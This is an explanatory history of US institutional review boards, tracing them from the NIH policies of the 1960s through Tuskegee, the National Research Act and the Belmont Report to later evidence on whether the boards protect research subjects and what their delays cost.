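None of this applied to the universities and hospitals that received NIH grants. Panels of scientists judged the merit of each proposal, but the NIH gave them no ethical rules to apply. Once they approved a project, the researcher could continue for up to seven years, restrained only by conscience and whatever rules his institution had. In the late 1950s the NIH considered adopting the Nuremberg Code or something like it, but officials could not write one code that suited every kind of biomedical experiment.

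Few institutions had written their own rules for clinical research. In 1962 researchers at Boston University surveyed 86 departments of medicine, and 52 replied. Nine of those had a document on procedures for clinical research, and only two of the documents applied to all such research. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

### Cancer cells in Brooklyn

Shannon was alarmed when a surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient. The transplant failed. The surgeon had not consulted anyone else at the university, and Shannon thought the operation had never been likely to help the patient or teach anyone anything.

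Shannon commissioned a study of the NIH's responsibilities from Robert Livingston, one of his officials. Livingston reported in November 1964 that the profession had no accepted code for clinical research and that the law was unclear. Yet he advised against federal standards, which he expected to "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. Shannon found this advice "wholly unsatisfactory". It implied that what scientists did inside their own institutions was no concern of the agency funding them.

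By then there was a public scandal. In July 1963 doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn had injected live cancer cells into 22 patients. Chester Southam, a cancer researcher from the Sloan-Kettering Institute, wanted to know whether people weakened by other diseases would reject the cells as healthy people did. The doctors told the patients they were going to do something experimental, but did not mention the cancer cells or ask for written consent. New York's disciplinary authorities found Southam and Emanuel Mandel, the hospital's director of medicine, guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct. Both received a year's probation.

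The Public Health Service had helped pay for the research. When a related lawsuit reached a state court, the hospital demanded that the service take over its defence. The service refused, and the parties eventually settled.

In September 1965 Shannon took the problem to the National Advisory Health Council, a group of outside advisers. One participant warned that if the Southam case came to court, the service would "look pretty bad" for having no way even to find out about such problems. Shannon called keeping the government out of trouble a minor responsibility and encouraging sound research the major one. He argued that a doctor looking for new knowledge might no longer be able to judge objectively what was right for the patient, and should therefore discuss the experiment with his peers before starting.

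The Council agreed. On 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, ordered the Service to give no grant for clinical research on human beings unless a committee of the researcher's colleagues had first reviewed the plan. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. Each committee had to work out for itself what these terms meant.

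The legal basis was modest. *HEW Proposed Policy on the Protection of Human Subjects* (1975), a law review note, traces it to a statute that lets the head of a federal department make rules for the department's own business. The government could refuse to fund an experiment, so it did not need the power to forbid one.

Grants had become so important to medical research that few universities could ignore the condition. In July 1966 the service extended it to all its grants for research on human subjects. It also replaced the separate assurance for each grant with a single one covering the whole institution. Officials hoped universities would then send privately funded experiments through the same committees. Some social psychologists objected that their studies depended on deceiving people, and other researchers complained about red tape, but Frankel found little serious opposition.

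The service enforced its rules less strictly than it threatened to. It kept the right to reject a dangerous proposal even if the local committee had approved it. But in 1967, after some institutions complained that certifying the review of each application was a bother, the service dropped the certification requirement for two years. During that time it could not be sure that an institution had even noticed that a particular project involved human subjects.

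### Beecher's examples and Willowbrook

In June 1966, four months after the order, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an article by Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, describing 22 studies that he considered unethical. In one, doctors had withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and some of the men developed rheumatic fever. Another was Southam's experiment. Beecher wrote that many of the patients had never received a satisfactory explanation of the risks.

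The American College of Surgeons (2022) credits Beecher's article with disproving a common belief that American researchers behaved ethically without bureaucratic oversight. Because he drew on work by respected scientists, nobody could blame the problem on a few quacks. But the article came too late to have caused the 1966 order, and Beecher was not campaigning for boards. In 1959 he had written that most rules for human experiments were likely to do harm, and he still thought a conscientious investigator was a patient's best protection.

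One of his examples came from the Willowbrook State School, an institution on Staten Island for children with intellectual disabilities. Starting in 1956, Saul Krugman and his colleagues deliberately infected some of the children with hepatitis. They argued that nearly every child there would catch it anyway, and the children in the study would get better care in a special ward. The research did help distinguish two forms of the disease, now called hepatitis A and B.

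The parents had signed consent forms, but *Preserving Public Trust* (National Academies, 2001) and other accounts question how freely they consented. When overcrowding closed the school to ordinary admissions in 1964, the research ward still had places. A family that could no longer cope at home might therefore have had to choose between the experiment and no place.

Krugman later pointed out in his defence that several official bodies had reviewed and approved the studies, including a committee at his university. The reviewers had accepted his argument that the children were going to be infected anyway. They could instead have asked why the state was running a school in which almost every child caught hepatitis.

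### Tuskegee

The Tuskegee study began in 1932 in Macon County, Alabama, where syphilis was common and most black families were poor. Doctors from the Public Health Service wanted to observe what untreated syphilis did to black men. They enrolled 399 men with the disease and, for comparison, 201 without it. The doctors did not tell the men with syphilis what they had. They said they were treating "bad blood", a local term for various illnesses, and handed out aspirin and tonics. They described a painful, purely diagnostic spinal tap as a special free treatment so that the men would accept it.

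The researchers had planned to watch the men for less than a year, but decided to follow them until death so they could examine the bodies. Families who agreed to an autopsy received money for the burial. The CDC, the federal public health agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was running the study by the time it ended. According to its page *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*, people in the community knew about the study but thought it was a special government health programme.

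When the study began, the standard treatment for syphilis was long, toxic and only partly effective. By 1947 doctors had penicillin, which was far better, but the researchers still withheld it. They had also given local doctors lists of men not to treat, and during the Second World War they arranged for the draft board to excuse their subjects from the army's required treatment. Some men got penicillin elsewhere, often for other illnesses. Later estimates of how many men the disease killed ranged from 28 to more than 100. Some of the men infected their wives, and some children were born with syphilis.

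The researchers openly published about a dozen papers on the study in medical journals. The 1966 order required universities to review experiments funded by Public Health Service grants, but it did not cover this study, which the Service's own staff ran.

Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the service in San Francisco, heard colleagues talking about the study and asked for the papers. He wrote to his superiors in 1966 to object. They called him to a meeting in Atlanta, where an official angrily defended the study. He left the service but wrote again in November 1968, pointing out that all the subjects were black and that the study was wrong and politically dangerous.

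The second letter led the CDC to convene a panel of outside experts in February 1969. The panel met for an afternoon to discuss whether to end the study and treat the survivors. Gene Stollerman, a professor of medicine, argued for treatment. Others feared that penicillin might cause dangerous reactions in elderly men, and thought it would probably come too late to help them much. One member urged the officials to take advantage of a study that nobody could ever repeat. The panel advised the CDC to continue without treating the men, and to seek the support of the county's doctors. It had no black members and did not hear from any of the subjects.

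The panel met once and could only advise, so it was not an IRB. But it had the facts and weighed risks against benefits, which is much of what a review board is supposed to do, and it still reached a terrible decision. Its argument about penicillin was at least a medical one, but it was no reason to hide the choice from the men. A doctor who thought the treatment too risky could have explained the risk and let each man decide.

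Buxtun eventually gave his documents to the Associated Press. Jean Heller's story appeared in the *Washington Star* on 25 July 1972, and newspapers across the country followed it. Even some officials then criticised the study. Don Prince of the CDC's venereal disease branch said it should have ended after the war and the participants should have been given penicillin, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *50 years later* (2022). He also thought it had added to knowledge about syphilis by showing that illness and death among untreated people were less common than doctors had believed.

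The government appointed another panel, which considered much the same evidence as the first. This panel had different members, several of them black, and a different question to answer. It also knew that the public was watching closely and would read its conclusions. On its advice, an assistant secretary for health ended the study on 16 November 1972 (Duval, 1972, *Memorandum Terminating the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*). The men sued and won a $9 million settlement, according to the Nashua Telegraph.

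### The bargain of 1974

The second Tuskegee panel thought local committees were not enough and wanted Congress to create a permanent national body with the power to regulate at least all federally funded research on people. After the hearings on Tuskegee in early 1973, Senator Hubert Humphrey introduced a bill for a National Human Experimentation Board, whose members the president would appoint. The board, which the philosopher Carl Elliott describes in The Hastings Center's *The Overlooked Father of Modern Research Protections*, would have both written the rules and reviewed federally funded medical research itself. Other histories credit the proposal for a national regulator to Senator Edward Kennedy, who ran the hearings and, like Humphrey, wanted stronger control than he got.

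Medical organisations fought the idea, and Humphrey's bill failed. Meanwhile, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), to which the Public Health Service belonged, hurried to issue its own rules. It had already extended the service's policy to all its grants and contracts in 1971, and on 30 May 1974 it made the policy a formal regulation. That August, DHEW (1974) wrote that under the regulation it would support no activity that put a human subject at risk unless the applicant had set up a committee to review it.

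Congress passed the National Research Act a month after the regulation appeared. Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 865* records a Senate vote of 72 to 14, and the House approved it by 311 to 10. President Nixon signed it on 12 July. The first part of the Act created federal awards for training scientists, so researchers had good reason to want the bill that contained the protections.

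The law the U.S. Congress passed required applicants for grants or contracts for research on human subjects to show that they had established "an Institutional Review Board". It also set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, the body that reported on psychosurgery, and gave its 11 members less than three years to work out ethical principles. The Commission could recommend rules but not enforce them. Elliott calls the law "watered-down" because it left oversight to the kind of committee that already existed.

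Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, two specialists in health law, note in The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* (2024) that researchers preferred local boards, which were supposed to know the scientists, the patients and the community. But a university has a financial interest in approving its own researchers' projects. A national regulator would not have had this conflict, though it might have been slower and would have known less about each hospital.

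Rothstein and Wolf also write that the Act covered all federally funded research. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who worked on federal bioethics policy, corrected them in a published reply, noting that the requirement for boards applied only to research that DHEW supported or conducted. The wording of the Act supports him, since it refers to grants and contracts "under this Act" and amends the law governing the Public Health Service. An experimenter who had private money, as Robert Heath often had, could still work without a board.

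Capron added that the Act did provide for a permanent national body, an advisory council to succeed the Commission. The council would have had no power to approve or stop experiments. DHEW never put it to work because the department decided that a new temporary commission, which Congress created in 1978, made it unnecessary. Other temporary commissions followed. According to Rothstein and Wolf, the country had had no national bioethics commission since 2017.

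### The Belmont Report

The best-known work of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects is *The Belmont Report* (1978), which is short and general. The commissioners started with seven principles and cut them to three. They asked the department to adopt the report whole as a statement of policy, so that boards, scientists and officials would have a shared way to think about hard cases.

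- **Respect for persons** means letting people decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In research, this requires informed consent.
- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm, and making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as one can. Researchers and boards must therefore assess the risks and benefits systematically.
- **Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Researchers must not choose subjects merely because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate.

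The Commission used the Tuskegee syphilis study to explain justice. The researchers had studied disadvantaged, rural black men, although syphilis was not confined to them.

The principles can conflict, even within a single case. Respect for persons seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer, but prison may pressure them so much that the same principle calls for protecting them from the offer. The Michigan judges had faced a similar problem in Kaimowitz. The Commission did not rank the principles or say how to settle such conflicts. Critics have also complained that it focused too much on individuals and too little on communities.

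The commissioners also had to decide what counted as research. Older court decisions were little help. In 1767 an English court punished a surgeon for trying a new procedure without the patient's consent, and for a long time judges treated an experiment as a kind of malpractice. In 1935 a Michigan court accepted that medicine needed some experimentation, as long as the patient knew and agreed and the doctor did not stray too far from accepted methods. These courts identified an experiment by how unusual the treatment was.

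The Commission distinguished research from medical practice by purpose. Medical practice aims only to help a particular patient and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge," a phrase still used in the Common Rule. A doctor who tries something new on one patient is therefore not necessarily doing research, while a study that compares two drugs is research even if doctors prescribe both every day. The Commission said that a project with any element of research should go to a board.

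This definition was clearer than the courts' test, and it explains why a board reviews even a harmless questionnaire. But it left a large gap, because an untested treatment can be as dangerous as an experiment, and only the experiment needs a board's permission. The surgeon who transplanted the animal kidney could have said he was only trying to save his patient. Most psychosurgeons were in private practice and could say much the same. The Commission saw the danger and recommended that doctors test radically new procedures in formal research at an early stage, but the definition did not require it.

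### The rules of 1981 and 1991

In 1981 the department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, replaced its 1974 regulation with one based on the Commission's recommendations. The new rule turned the principles into criteria for approving a study. It also barred boards from weighing long-range effects. Rothstein and Wolf cite a study of 22 countries in which only the United States forbade its boards to consider the implications for society.

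Other federal agencies still had their own rules. Capron counts 22 that supported or conducted research on people. In December 1981 the new presidential commission recommended that they all adopt the department's regulation as a common core, and thought a task force could complete the work in 180 days. It took until 18 June 1991, when 15 departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991), the notice announcing it, lists agencies as different as the Department of Agriculture and NASA.

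Agreeing on the rule had taken the agencies so much effort that nobody tried to revise it for 20 years. The revision then took six more years, and the agencies dropped or weakened most of the major changes they had proposed. Capron blames the delay, because so many overdue changes had piled up that almost every interested group found something to oppose.

### Why the boards stayed local

The boards became a legal requirement in stages. The NIH had a procedure for its own hospital, the Brooklyn scandal gave Shannon a reason to require something similar of grantees, and Tuskegee gave Congress a reason to put the requirement in a statute. At each stage, extending an arrangement that scientists already knew was easier than inventing a new one. By 1974 many research institutions had a board, and nobody had yet tried a national regulator of human experiments.

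Historians and participants disagree about what the people in charge were trying to achieve. Shannon said he wanted to protect subjects, and his conduct supports that claim. He overruled advisers who had recommended that the NIH leave the matter largely alone, and he was worried about the kidney transplant even though it had not caused a public scandal. Frankel's evidence comes mostly from the officials, who would describe their own motives favorably. But he finished his interviews in 1971, before the Tuskegee story broke, so the officials were not defending themselves against that scandal.

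Fear of lawsuits mattered too. The warning about looking bad in court came from a private meeting, which makes it more convincing than a public statement would be. The 1966 policy also put the main responsibility on the researcher's institution, which suited an agency that had just refused to defend a hospital. But there was also a practical reason to rely on institutions. In 1970 the NIH made more than 11,000 research grants, and about 30 percent involved human subjects. Officials doubted that the government could supervise so much work from Washington, and most thought it would be improper to try.

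The wish to avoid stronger regulation explains the events of 1974 better than those of 1966. In 1965 a congressman was asking about privacy in federally funded personality tests, but there was no serious proposal for a national board to regulate medical experiments, as there was by 1973. Capron describes DHEW as "scrambling" to show Congress that legislation was unnecessary. CSPO's *Health Research Policy*, a timeline from a science policy centre, reports that the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration preferred their own regulations to an independent body. They were also under threat of litigation, so the two motives probably reinforced each other.

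DHEW may have hoped to prevent a law altogether, or to keep control of research away from a new national agency. It achieved only the second. In July 1974 Congress required the same local committees that the department's May regulation relied on, and the department remained responsible for supervising them.

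## Have review boards made research safer?

Nobody knows how many people review boards have saved from harm in the half century since the National Research Act. The United States had about 2,300 boards in 2021, run by some 1,800 organisations, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that the two agencies overseeing the boards checked whether boards followed the rules but had never assessed how well boards protected people. The other evidence comes mainly from investigations of deaths and from an undercover test in 2009, in which one of three boards approved a dangerous study that the GAO had made up.

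### Why nobody has measured it

In 2011 Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the NIH, and her colleague Lura Abbott published a systematic review of studies evaluating American boards. The studies mostly measured things like who sat on the boards, how long reviews took and whether different boards treated the same protocol alike. Grady said there had been 45 studies in 20 to 30 years and that "none even attempted to measure" how effective the boards were, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*.

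The GAO concluded that there was still no validated measure of how well a board protects people, citing four reviews, the latest from 2020. One of the four, *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* (Abdirisak), examined ten existing tools for rating boards. Its researchers complained that boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to other people's work.

Money is part of the problem, but the main difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the board. Suppose all twelve patients in the electrode trial come through unharmed. The board may have prevented an injury by demanding a change to the protocol. But the surgeon might have been careful anyway, the FDA might have caught the fault first, or twelve patients might have been too few for a rare complication to appear. The law requires review, so researchers can't settle the matter by randomly exempting some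 trials.

Counting injuries would not work well either, since a board that reviews cancer drugs will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires. While revising the Common Rule, federal agencies considered a national database of adverse events, meaning anything medically bad that happens to a subject during a study. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the numbers would be comparable.

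Some experts have suggested indirect measures, such as having outsiders sit in on meetings, or sending boards mock protocols with known faults to see which faults the boards notice. Researchers could also ask subjects whether the consent form prepared them for what happened. Their answers would help judge consent forms, but people can feel safe in a dangerous study, like the men at Tuskegee who thought they were in a health programme.

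### What inspectors find

The FDA inspects boards that review research on drugs and medical devices. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers research that the department conducts or supports. Many boards answer to both. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed 1,599 inspections and OHRP completed 88. At that pace, OHRP would need more than 200 years to inspect every organisation it oversees once.

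The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4 percent of its inspections. OHRP found that the board had broken a rule in 52 percent of its routine inspections, though it made only 29 of these in those twelve years. The difference probably has more to do with the inspections than with the boards. An FDA inspector looks at no more than three protocols, and the 4 percent includes only the worst cases. OHRP sends eight to ten people, who go through 30 to 50 studies, and its figure includes any breach.

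Neither figure measures safety. The FDA's warning letters most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures, but a board that keeps good minutes can still make bad decisions. OHRP also found more worrying problems, such as boards approving a study without enough information about its risks.

Even regulators can find it hard to say whether a board was wrong. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 American hospitals and clinics randomly assigned premature babies to a higher or lower level of oxygen. Both levels were within professional guidelines. The babies on less oxygen had less of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections faulted the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, for approving consent forms that did not describe these risks. The office then suspended its enforcement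 while it wrote guidance on which risks count as "reasonably foreseeable". It was still finishing that guidance in January 2023.

### Jesse Gelsinger and Ellen Roche

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. They were testing whether the treatment was safe, and did not expect it to help him. He died four days later of an inflammatory reaction that shut down his kidneys, liver and lungs, as The National Memo's *RFK Jr. Rips Away Protection Of Human Subjects In Medical Trials* recounts.

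The university's board, the FDA and a national committee on gene therapy had all reviewed the trial, so lack of expertise does not explain this failure very well. The worst failure was in follow-up. The FDA concluded that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough to stop the trial, and that the researchers had not reported them promptly. The consent form also failed to mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus.

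The lead researcher, James Wilson, had a stake in the company sponsoring the trial. Nobody proved that this affected his decisions. But a board depends on researchers to tell it when something goes wrong, and his stake gave him a financial reason to continue the trial.

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University's asthma centre, volunteered for a study there of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. She inhaled hexamethonium, a drug that doctors had once used for high blood pressure, and died about a month later of lung damage.

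The researcher had searched for evidence of danger, but his main database went back only to 1966, so he missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. The board missed them too, and did not insist on better evidence that the drug was safe to inhale. This was a failure of both information and expertise, since a specialist in the drug might have known where to look. Follow-up also failed, because the researcher carried on without telling the board that the first volunteer had developed a cough and shortness of breath.

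OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins that July. Its investigators found that the university's review board had not discussed most new protocols individually at its meetings. Within days, OHRP began letting studies resume under a plan to correct the faults.

In a third case, a 47-year-old man died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure the researchers told subjects about them. The lead researcher had also repeatedly left the trial to a man not licensed to practise medicine in the United States. The GAO described the case in its testimony to Congress about its undercover test (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

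### The device that did not exist

The test grew out of a congressional inquiry into a study of the antibiotic Ketek. Representative Bart Stupak said that a commercial board, Copernicus, had let the study continue without examining reports of fraud. According to BioWorld, Stupak's committee wanted to know whether boards were rubber-stamping studies and whether researchers were shopping around for quick, cheap approval.

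GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a product to help women heal after surgery. The product matched several of the FDA's examples of a significant risk device. The investigators sent a deliberately vague protocol to three independent review boards, which do not belong to any institution that does or sponsors research.

One board asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned. Another wanted a diagram of the planned incisions. The investigators gave up on both boards because they did not know enough to answer these requests. An employee of one board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing the board had ever seen.

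The third board thought it was "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously after minor edits. The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Nobody there checked, though a search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance.

The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identified the third board as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Its head, Daniel Dueber, told BioWorld that boards were not required to check applicants' credentials and that the trial had looked low-risk. The first point fairly excuses Coast for missing the forged licence, but it does not explain why its members saw little danger in a protocol that alarmed another board. They lacked judgement or expertise as well as information. In April 2009 Coast announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in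 federal sting*.

The investigators had picked boards for their light paperwork, so the result does not show that a third of all boards would have approved the device. They also set up a fake board with a website, invented officials and a mailbox. They advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered the board with HHS, which did not verify the details. A real company then asked the fake board to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery. Kutz noted that the board could legally have agreed without registering, because the trial was privately funded and did not involve an FDA-regulated product.

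### Boards that work for a fee

Independent boards have since taken over much of the work. Their share of the investigational drug research in the FDA's data rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. By then two companies backed by private equity firms, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the research that independent boards reviewed. Copernicus had merged into WCG.

Independent boards have a conflict of interest because the client pays the board and can take the next study elsewhere if the board is slow or difficult. Most of the experts the GAO interviewed worried that investors' emphasis on profit or speed might make boards pay less attention to harm. But some people in the field told the GAO that independent boards had well-trained staff and more resources than university boards, which rely largely on unpaid volunteers. The two boards that resisted the fake protocol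 were also independent.

University boards have conflicts too. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, a quarter of those who reported a conflict of interest with a protocol had voted on such a protocol anyway. The FDA took official action after 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent overall. But most of the violations behind those actions may have been procedural, and nobody has shown that subjects fare worse under either kind of board.

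### Federal oversight since 2023

The GAO asked HHS to examine ways of measuring whether boards work and to adopt suitable ones. HHS consulted an advisory committee and held a public meeting in October 2024 where experts discussed four approaches, but it adopted none of them. The GAO still marked the recommendation as implemented because it judged that the consultations met the recommendation's intent.

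The FDA made more progress on inspections. It found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulated but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Doing the same for every board would take three times as many inspections as it does now.

OHRP has become much weaker. The Trump administration disbanded the advisory committee in spring 2025, and the office shrank to about 10 people, compared with about 40 at full staffing, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Its director, Molly Klote, lost her job that July after six months (Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*). In December 2025 HHS told the GAO that staff cuts were slowing its work on choosing which boards to inspect.

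OHRP can no longer easily run investigations like the one it carried out at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. In 2021 it learned that a subject in a depression study there had died by suicide, and it went on to find problems across the institute, including in how its board reviewed research. Lisa Buchanan, who then ran OHRP's compliance division, said the case took up 60 to 70 percent of the division's time, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. OHRP halted all the institute's HHS-funded clinical research and lifted the ban in October 2024. The institute then signed an agreement that called for at least one official visit within a year, but PureSource News reports that the visit has not happened.

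### Would research have become safer anyway?

The best argument for the boards is that studies like Tuskegee seem to have become rare where review applies. Nobody has counted such studies before and after boards were introduced, but the Tuskegee researchers and many of those Beecher criticised published their work openly. Researchers at an American university would find that hard today, since most medical journals expect authors to say that a board approved the work.

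It is also easy to see how review could make research safer. Southam's team could inject patients with cancer cells without telling them because nobody required the team to write down what patients would be told, whereas a modern board would ask for the consent form.

Researchers probably also change their plans before a board sees them. A surgeon who expects questions about animal tests has a reason to run them before applying. This is one reason a high approval rate proves little. The board might approve everything, or researchers might have learned not to submit bad protocols. The undercover test is a small piece of evidence for deterrence, since the investigators abandoned two applications when the questions became too hard. A real company with a bad device might have done the same, or it might have applied to a fourth board.

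The threat of suspension gives universities some reason to comply, because one that loses permission to do federally funded research on people can lose a great deal of money and embarrass its best scientists. But suspension is rare. OHRP imposed no restrictions on any board or institution for the violations it found between 2010 and 2021, and the FDA restricted eight boards. At Johns Hopkins and in New York, the suspension came after someone had died.

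Other things changed as review boards spread, so the timing alone cannot show which change made research safer. Lobotomies had become much rarer before the government required boards at universities. Press coverage ended the Tuskegee study, and a lawyer stopped the Michigan operation. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and researchers to get consent in most drug trials.

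Of the other possible explanations for any improvement in safety, professional norms are the hardest to separate from the effect of the boards, because board members share those norms. Committees approved both the Willowbrook hepatitis studies and the Michigan operation. Boards may therefore do more to make careless researchers meet the standards of their time than to raise those standards.

Lawsuits and the press are poor substitutes for board review. They usually need a victim or a witness who knows what happened, and the patients in Brooklyn did not. Drug regulation also has gaps. The researcher in Roche's study had not applied to the FDA for permission to use the inhaled drug, so the university's board was the main outside check before Roche took it.

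Boards have therefore probably prevented some serious abuses, especially ones that depended on hiding the facts from subjects. There is much less direct evidence. It shows that some boards can recognise a dangerous protocol and that regulators can shut down research at a failing institution, but it gives no estimate of how many injuries review prevents. A larger version of the 2009 test, with mock protocols sent to a few hundred boards, would at least show how often boards miss a serious danger. The GAO listed mock protocols as an option for HHS.

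## What have review boards cost, and where did they overreach?

Review boards take up researchers' time and delay studies, a few of which would have saved lives. In 2011 Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, estimated that the delay of a single heart attack trial had led to more than 6,000 deaths, but that number rests on a doubtful assumption. The smaller burdens are better documented, and many of them arose when boards or regulators applied rules written for dangerous experiments to research that could hardly hurt anyone.

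Nobody has a good total for the financial cost either. Whitney and Schneider cited scattered figures for what researchers spend complying with ethics rules, the highest being 15 percent of a research budget.

### Forty-three sites and one protocol

In a 2006 article, Lee Green and colleagues described the everyday burden of getting one protocol reviewed at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites. They had designed their observational study to qualify for expedited review by a single board member. Ten sites expedited it, thirty-one sent it to the full board, one exempted it even though it did not qualify, and one rejected it as too risky.

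Going through board review took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, some of them three or more times, but only 12 percent asked for changes to the study's substance or procedures. Most of the resubmissions concerned the wording of the consent form. Twenty-three sites required sections that did not apply to the study, and five wanted doctors to sign a privacy form covering health information that the researchers did not plan to request from them. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

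The strict boards may have been right even where other boards disagreed. When researchers complained that a New Zealand committee was overzealous, Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, replied that it might equally have been the only committee to notice the risks. But this does not excuse a board that made a study riskier, and the site that exempted the veterans study and the site that banned it cannot both have been right.

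Boards can be much quicker than this. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study of quality improvement through 14 boards. Twelve gave it expedited review, and approval took 14 days on average. The local researchers took longer to submit their applications, an average of 45 days. Patel, Stevens and Puga suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules delayed these submissions.

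### The Michigan checklist

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. These infections may have been killing as many as 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States when *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) tested a way to prevent them.

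The Johns Hopkins University researchers worked with 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors had to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The CDC already recommended all five steps. Staff followed a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped colleagues who skipped a step.

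Before the programme, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one day on which one patient has a catheter). Within three months the median was zero. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 18 months. The researchers could not randomise because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Also, 48 units supplied no figures from before the programme, but the 53 units with continuous records showed a similar improvement. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections fell by 60 percent during an English programme modelled on Michigan's, though hospitals varied widely in how they detected and reported them. The checklist probably worked, but its exact effect is uncertain.

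The Johns Hopkins board had exempted the project as research on existing records. After the results appeared, a reader complained to the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). In July 2007 OHRP ruled that the exemption did not apply, because the records had not existed when the researchers applied and the project tested a change in care. The researchers had also stated hypotheses in their applications and called the programme a "study intervention" in print. OHRP concluded that the project needed a board's approval and the informed consent of its subjects, including the doctors and nurses as well as the patients. In November it sent the same finding to the Michigan hospital association.

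This was a reasonable reading of the regulation, since the project was plainly designed to produce general knowledge. But it made little sense as a way to protect patients, because few would object to staff washing their hands.

The ruling confused the hospitals, and the researchers had to pause their follow-up data collection, according to *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. In *A Lifesaving Checklist*, the surgeon Gawande (2007) wrote in the *New York Times* that the government had shut down a programme that had saved more than 1,500 lives in 18 months. He probably overstated the number, at least for the checklist. The units had reported 695 catheter infections a year before the study, so preventing all of them for 18 months could hardly have saved 1,500 people. The figure may include lives saved by the project's other measures, such as those against pneumonia.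 But his main complaint was fair. He wrote that failing to do this kind of research posed a far greater risk to patients than the research did.

About six weeks later the Office for Human Research Protections (2008) closed the case. The hospitals were now using the checklist only to care for patients, and they sent Johns Hopkins data that did not identify anyone, so the project no longer needed board review. The office added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. Drew's *OHRP Concludes Case Regarding Johns Hopkins University Research on Hospital Infections* (2008), the public announcement, quotes the office's acting director saying that the rules "should not have inhibited this activity".

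Officials had completely changed their message to hospitals, but they never withdrew the original finding. Strictly speaking, they did not contradict it either, because only a board could have granted the waiver.

Pronovost then asked about using the same five steps in other states. The Office for Human Research Protections answered in *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) that adopting the programme solely to improve care was not research, even though Johns Hopkins would study the infection rates. The rules could apply to the programme itself if anyone started it for a research purpose, or altered or controlled it to answer a research question.

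A hospital may therefore need a board's approval to introduce a checklist in half its wards and compare them with the rest, although no patient is worse off than before. It needs no approval to introduce the checklist everywhere at once without checking whether it works. One reason to treat research differently is that a doctor who wants an answer may put the study ahead of the patient, but finding an answer and caring for the patient hardly conflict when the study is about hand washing. Pronovost also worried that requiring separate approval at every site would be unfair, noting that 40 percent of Michigan's hospitals are rural, according to Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*.

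### Counting the lives lost to delay

An Australian group made an early attempt to count deaths from ethics review. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and improvements in survival saved roughly 360 more people each year. Review had delayed one cancer trial by about two months, a sixth of a year, so the group concluded that 60 people had died because of the delay. This estimate treats a single trial as if all progress against cancer depended on it.

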